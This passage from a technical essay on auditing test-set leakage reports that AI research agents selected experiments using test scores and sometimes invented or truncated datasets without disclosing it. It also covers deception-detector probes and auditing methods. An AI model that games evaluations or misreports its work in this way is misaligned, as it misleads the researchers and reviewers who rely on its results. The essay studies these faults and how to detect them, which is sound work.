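Selection is harder to audit when an AI system runs the whole study. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results.

In their first check, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that had not seen those labels should score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Six of 40 runs exceeded the limit, but they traced these to systems that had used only part of the data or invented a dataset, sometimes without disclosing it in the paper. They found no sign of training on the test data.

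They then tested whether selection depended on the test results by changing those results. For each of 20 projects, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on training and validation data now had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. Each system chose among the five experiments ten times per project in both conditions. The table shows how often each system chose the best or worst experiment, judged by training and validation scores.

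| System | Best, original test scores | Best, reversed | Worst, original test scores | Worst, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have made similar choices in both conditions. Both systems therefore used the scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them more. The 200 choices per condition come from only 20 projects, but that does not explain differences this large. Avoiding an experiment with good validation results and a terrible test score can be defensible, since the mismatch may point to a bug. It is still selection on the test data and should be reported in the final paper.

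### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo and colleagues also measured how well an auditor can find such faults afterwards. For each of four faults, including data leakage and selection on test results, they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project from the paper alone, then with the code and full workflow logs. Its overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about what guessing would give, to 74.0%.

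With the logs, the model caught 67% of the projects that had selected on test results, up from 32% without them, while its false alarm rate barely changed, from 25% to 27%. The logs help because they contain the experiments that the paper leaves out. But if one project in ten had this fault, only 22% of the alarms would be correct, so a person would have to check each one. A more capable model might do better, but the researchers planted some of the faults by hand, especially data leakage, and edited the logs to match. Such faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

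Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. For a study like the running example, the log should record all 32 test scores if anyone computed them, when each was computed, and when the researcher chose the layer. A list of only the final settings would look the same whether or not the researcher had looked at the test scores before choosing.

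## Why a passed audit can still be wrong

A selector can pass every check described so far and still have used the test labels. The test set may be too small to show the gain from using them, or the labels may have influenced the choice through something other than the code.

### Rescoring the chosen probe on fresh responses

The most direct check on a published score is to collect new responses from the same domain and score the chosen probe again. Suppose a researcher tested 32 equally good layer probes, each with a true AUROC of 0.70, and published the highest score. With 100 responses per class and a correlation of 0.9 between the probes' errors, the best-of-*k* formula predicts that the published score will exceed the true AUROC by 0.024 on average. The score should fall by that amount, on average, on a fresh sample of the same size.

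A single score has a standard error of 0.037, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 0.037 × √2 = 0.052. The actual value is closer to 0.051, because the highest of 32 scores varies slightly less than a single score. The expected drop is less than half of this standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about 8% of the time, barely above the test's false alarm rate.

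Larger samples don't help if both samples grow together, because the drop and its standard error both shrink as 1/√*n*. With 400 responses per class, the drop is 0.012 and its standard error is 0.026. Enlarging only the fresh sample helps very little, because the original score keeps its error of about 0.035. Even with an unlimited fresh sample, the test would detect the drop only about 10% of the time.

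Checking more domains does help. Suppose the researcher peeked separately in each of *D* unrelated domains, and the auditor collects a fresh sample in every one. The average drop is still 0.024, but its standard error is now 0.051/√*D*. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop, it must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

*D* = (2.80 × 0.051 / 0.024)² ≈ 35.

A one-sided test, which tests only for a drop, would need about 28 domains, and few studies have that many. For example, Collins and colleagues' 22 deepfake datasets form only 12 families.

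The calculation assumes that the drop and its standard error are the same in every domain, that errors in different domains are independent, and that the researcher chose a layer separately for each domain. If the researcher instead chose one layer by its average score over all 35 domains, the gain from luck would also shrink by a factor of √35, and the test would be no more powerful than with one domain. If the layers really differ in quality, as in the earlier model, luck adds only 0.009 to the winning layer's score, and the auditor would need well over 200 domains.

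An auditor who has all 32 probes can measure the drop much more precisely by comparing the winner's lead over the pool average on both samples. An unusually easy sample raises all the scores together, so it hardly affects the lead. The expected drop is still 0.024, but its standard error is only about 0.013, so three domains would be enough for 80% power. Auditors can't make this comparison if researchers publish only the final probe.

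### Failing to find a difference

Suppose the auditor rescores the probe in one domain and finds a drop of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.11. The result is compatible with both no drop and a large one, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that the two scores are equal.

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software bugs, than on similar bugs from the same projects. GPT-4.1 had to read a bug report and name up to three files that the real fix might have changed. It succeeded on 71 of 100 benchmark bugs and 61 of 100 matched ones. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap ran from −3 to +23, and the researchers rightly reported the result as inconclusive.

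The minimum detectable effect is usually defined as the smallest true effect that a test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.80 standard errors, or 0.14 for the rescored probe. Opoku and Banahene instead use the half-width of the 95% interval, which was 3.5 to 5.8 points in their arithmetic audits. A test detects a true effect of that size only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the half-width as above it.

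An auditor can use the two one-sided tests procedure to show that two scores are practically equal. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, such as 0.02. The auditor then tests whether the data rule out a drop of 0.02 or more, and separately whether they rule out a rise of 0.02 or more. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.02 and 0.02, the auditor can claim equivalence within the margin.

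For the rescored probe, the 90% interval extends 0.084 to either side of the estimate, so even an observed drop of exactly zero would not show equivalence. Larger samples help because they shrink the standard error while the margin stays fixed. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true drop is zero, the auditor would need about 5,600 responses per class in each sample.

An auditor concerned only about inflated scores can drop the second test, which leaves a non-inferiority test and reduces the requirement to about 4,000 per class. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of models trained with faulty automatic tests of their code, uses a non-inferiority test for performance on held-out tasks. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, with no measured change in held-out performance.

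In a Bayesian analysis that pooled seven of his tabular experiments, Roth called an effect null if its 94% interval lay entirely within 0.02 on either side of zero. The effect of preprocessing leaks was null by this rule, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.013. He called the effect of selection leaks inconclusive because its interval ran from −0.010 to 0.022, although several of his individual selection experiments found clear gains. He attributes the inconclusive result to pooling experiments whose effects differ widely.

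The choice of margin can determine whether an audit passes. Roth justifies a margin of 0.02 partly by placing it below the smallest effect his study could detect. But he gives that effect in standard deviations, and for the peeking experiment it converts to an AUROC difference of about 0.0025, which is well below the margin. In the running example, the gain of 0.018 from choosing among ten correlated candidates would count as practically zero under a margin of 0.02.

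### No room to improve

Peeking can add little to a score that is already close to its maximum. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic-regression probe scored 0.974 on one outside set and 0.706 on role-play. No selector could have raised the first score by more than 0.026, whatever labels it used. An auditor who tested only on that set might find no gain from a leaky selector and wrongly conclude that peeking is harmless on role-play too.

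The limit is usually lower than 1.0, because a selector can only choose from the probes in the pool. If a selector without leakage already chooses the best one, the headroom is zero and a leaky selector cannot do better. The auditor should therefore report the headroom beside any null result.

Ceiling effects can also hide the full size of a leak that an audit finds. When Opoku and Banahene planted correct answers, the effect was at least 49 points, but it could have been larger because the model's accuracy on the trained questions had reached 100%.

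A harder test domain would again leave some room for scores to improve. Another option is to compare catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. The AgentDecept probe had a high AUROC but missed most positives at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the choice of layer could still change its catch rate a lot.

### More seeds and wider intervals

A comparison based on a single seed can favour either selector by chance. Roth compared clean procedures that differed only in their seed and found that random forest scores had a median standard deviation of 0.0027. In about 10% of cases, another seed would have changed which algorithm appeared better. In the deepfake study, most of feature fusion's apparent lead on unseen families came from one of the three seeds.

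Averaging over seeds removes only part of the uncertainty. If *v*<sub>data</sub> is the variance due to the choice of test examples and *v*<sub>seed</sub> the variance between seeds, the average over *S* seeds has a variance of about

*v*<sub>data</sub> + *v*<sub>seed</sub>/*S*.

Opoku and Banahene trained each of their four contaminated models with four seeds. For one model, the leak's effect on reworded questions varied by 16 percentage points between runs, so a single seed could have given a misleading estimate. But the three extra seeds didn't narrow the interval for the share of the effect that their audit misses, because every run used the same questions.

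Confidence intervals may be too narrow. Roth tested the usual interval for five-fold cross-validation, which divides the standard deviation of the five fold scores by √5 and multiplies by 1.96. These nominal 95% intervals contained the AUROC from a held-out half of the data only 55% of the time. One reason is that the folds share training data, so their scores are not independent. Another is that five scores are too few for the multiplier 1.96. Using 2.78, the appropriate value for five scores, raised coverage to 70%.

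The 55% figure overstates the problem because the held-out AUROC is also an estimate. If the two halves of the data are equally noisy, even a perfect 95% interval would contain the held-out estimate only about 83% of the time. The wrong multiplier lowers the expected coverage further, to 76%, which still leaves a real shortfall of about 20 points. Roth recommends not dividing by √5, which raised coverage to about 87%, slightly above the 83% expected from a perfect interval.

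Ignoring groups in the data also narrows intervals. Yang and colleagues compared 100 pairs of bugs from only ten software projects. When they resampled projects as well as pairs, the interval for the 10-point gap widened to between −13 and +33 points.

A confidence interval that is correct for one fixed probe is wrong for the best of several. In the running example, an ordinary 95% interval around the highest of 32 scores would contain the winner's true AUROC about 91% of the time if the errors were correlated, and 44% if they were independent. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) found a much smaller effect when choosing among three to eight language models. Ordinary bounds with 99.5% nominal coverage had actual coverage between 99.32% and 99.5%, and corrected bounds had at least 99.75%.

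### Auditing the same test domain again

Suppose an audit finds that the layer 12 probe scores poorly on the test domain. The researcher changes how tokens are pooled, and the probe scores well when the audit is rerun. The new version would pass a label-replacement test even though a test score prompted the change. After ten such versions, the best score would be about 0.018 too high by chance if the versions are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

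Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes the same process in machine-learning competitions, where teams adjust their models after seeing their leaderboard scores.

Some audits use up the test domain faster than others. Comparing honest, random and leaky selectors produces real test scores, which a researcher can act on. The label-replacement test doesn't have to produce any scores. If the auditor reports only whether random labels changed the selector's choice, an honest researcher learns almost nothing about the real labels and can repeat the test freely.

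Using holdout results to build a classifier can inflate its measured accuracy far more than picking the best of a fixed list of candidates. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 rows with random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise, and split the rows evenly into a training set and a holdout. Their analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least 0.01 in size. A classifier that combined 500 of these features appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50%.

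That figure comes from adding up many small errors. A feature that passes the holdout check has, on average, a chance correlation of about 0.015 with the label on the holdout set. Adding 500 such independent features moves the average total 0.015 × √500 = 0.34 standard deviations toward the correct class, which gives an accuracy of 63%. The best of 10,000 useless classifiers fixed in advance would reach only about 52%.

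### The reusable holdout

The reusable holdout lets an analyst act on test results without gradually fitting to the test set. The analyst has access to the holdout only through an algorithm that releases very little information about it. The analyst can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as whether a detector classifies an example correctly. Dwork and colleagues call one version of this algorithm Thresholdout.

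1. Choose a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget *B*, the number of times the holdout may contradict the training data. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each question, compute the average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold plus some fresh noise, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
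4. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise added, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise limits how much any single holdout example can affect the answers, so an analyst who sees only those answers can't learn much about the chance patterns in this particular sample. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

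The guarantee covers *M* questions, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer given before the budget runs out is within ε of the true average for the population. Apart from constants and a further logarithmic factor, the holdout needs

(ln(*M*/β) / ε²) × √*B*

examples. The first part is what *M* questions fixed in advance would need, and √*B* is the price of letting the analyst react. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the budget grows more slowly than its square. *The Generic Holdout* notes that naive reuse supports only about as many adaptive questions as there are examples.

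The constants in the published theorem are very large. For 32 questions, a budget of one, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires nearly five million holdout examples, while the running example has 200 responses. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 holdout rows, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the simulation's looser settings.

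The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the holdout came from. If the holdout contains insider-trading responses, an accurate answer predicts the detector's accuracy on new responses from the same source. The guarantee therefore protects against the winner's curse, but not against higher scores that come from fitting a detector to that domain. If someone uses the answers to choose a layer that suits insider trading, the score is accurate for insider trading, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a similar score on sandbagging.

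Domain shift also makes the budget run out quickly. Thresholdout uses no budget when the training and holdout averages agree, but for a probe that is nearly perfect on its training domain and mediocre elsewhere, the gap between them exceeds the threshold on almost every question. After *B* such questions, the holdout is closed. The theorem allows the training set to be any other dataset, so a developer could use labelled responses from the test domain instead, but would then have labels from the supposedly unfamiliar domain.

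### Memory, publications and pretraining

The label-replacement test can't cover decisions made before the run, and some of them leave no record. A colleague's advice to "use the middle layers" may come from someone who saw the same test scores. A researcher who doesn't remember where an idea came from can't disclose it.

Published results can have the same effect. If several papers report that one kind of probe does well on a benchmark, other researchers may test it on the same benchmark, even if they choose their own settings without the test labels.

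If the language model was pretrained on the test scenarios and on discussions of which responses are deceptive, its activations may separate the two classes better than they would on new scenarios. Comparing selectors or replacing labels doesn't reveal this, because every candidate uses the same pretrained model.

Yang and colleagues suggest a sensible way to record such gaps. They examined nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on public benchmarks, for leaks through three routes, namely training data, retrieval during the test, and the test code. They rated a route "closed" only if they had complete evidence that it was blocked, and "unknown" if they had too little evidence either way. None of the 27 ratings was "closed", although they confirmed a leak in only four configurations. Such ratings still involve judgment. Two of the researchers independently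 coded 117 details and at first agreed on 90.

### A domain collected after the detector is frozen

One could reasonably object that auditing takes more work than it is worth. A careful audit requires grouping datasets, building leaky selectors and repeating runs, and it may still miss a gain of 0.024 and every leakage route outside the harness. A developer could instead freeze the detector, collect data from an entirely new domain, and score the detector on it once. Nobody can remember or publish results on data that don't exist yet, and a language model frozen before the data existed can't have trained on them.

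This test gives better evidence than a passed audit about performance on unfamiliar data, but some audits are still worth running. When the candidates are 32 linear probes on saved activations, replacing the labels and rerunning the selection takes very little compute and can find a bug before anyone pays for new data. The objection that audits are a waste is much more convincing against repeated score comparisons on one small domain.

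People do most of the work for a new domain. They have to design the scenarios, collect responses and label them without looking at the detector's scores. With 100 responses per class and an AUROC of 0.70, the 95% interval is about ±0.07. Narrowing it to ±0.03 takes about 580 responses per class. Opoku and Banahene designed a larger version of their audit with 800 public arithmetic problems and 900 that have never been public. They have frozen the questions but not run the audit, because their plan requires both of them to read a random sample first.

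A single new domain may also be unrepresentative. Yoo and Skapars's baseline scores on their three deception sets have a standard deviation of about 0.13. If new domains vary that much, it takes about seven of them to estimate a detector's average score across domains with a standard error of 0.05, however many responses each one contains.

A low score on a new domain doesn't show that anyone peeked at the test data, because the new domain may be harder. Scoring the whole candidate pool on it would help separate the two explanations. If every probe does badly, the domain is probably hard. If the chosen probe had a large lead on the old test domain but has none on the new one, its advantage didn't carry over, though this can also happen when the probe was chosen honestly.

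The developer has to freeze everything that affects the result, including the layer, weights, sign, threshold, text processing and exact version of the language model. If the provider updates the model, the activations change even if the probe stays the same. The developer should also set the rules for excluding ambiguous responses before scoring, since deciding afterwards which ones to remove can favour the detector.

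Newly collected data can also share material with older data. A team writing new deception scenarios may copy the prompt template of an old set, as DFDM reused videos from Celeb-DF. If the people who collect the data know how the detector works, they may choose cases that it handles well. And if the developer changes the detector after seeing its score on the new domain, that domain has become part of the selection process, so the next version needs to be tested on a different one.
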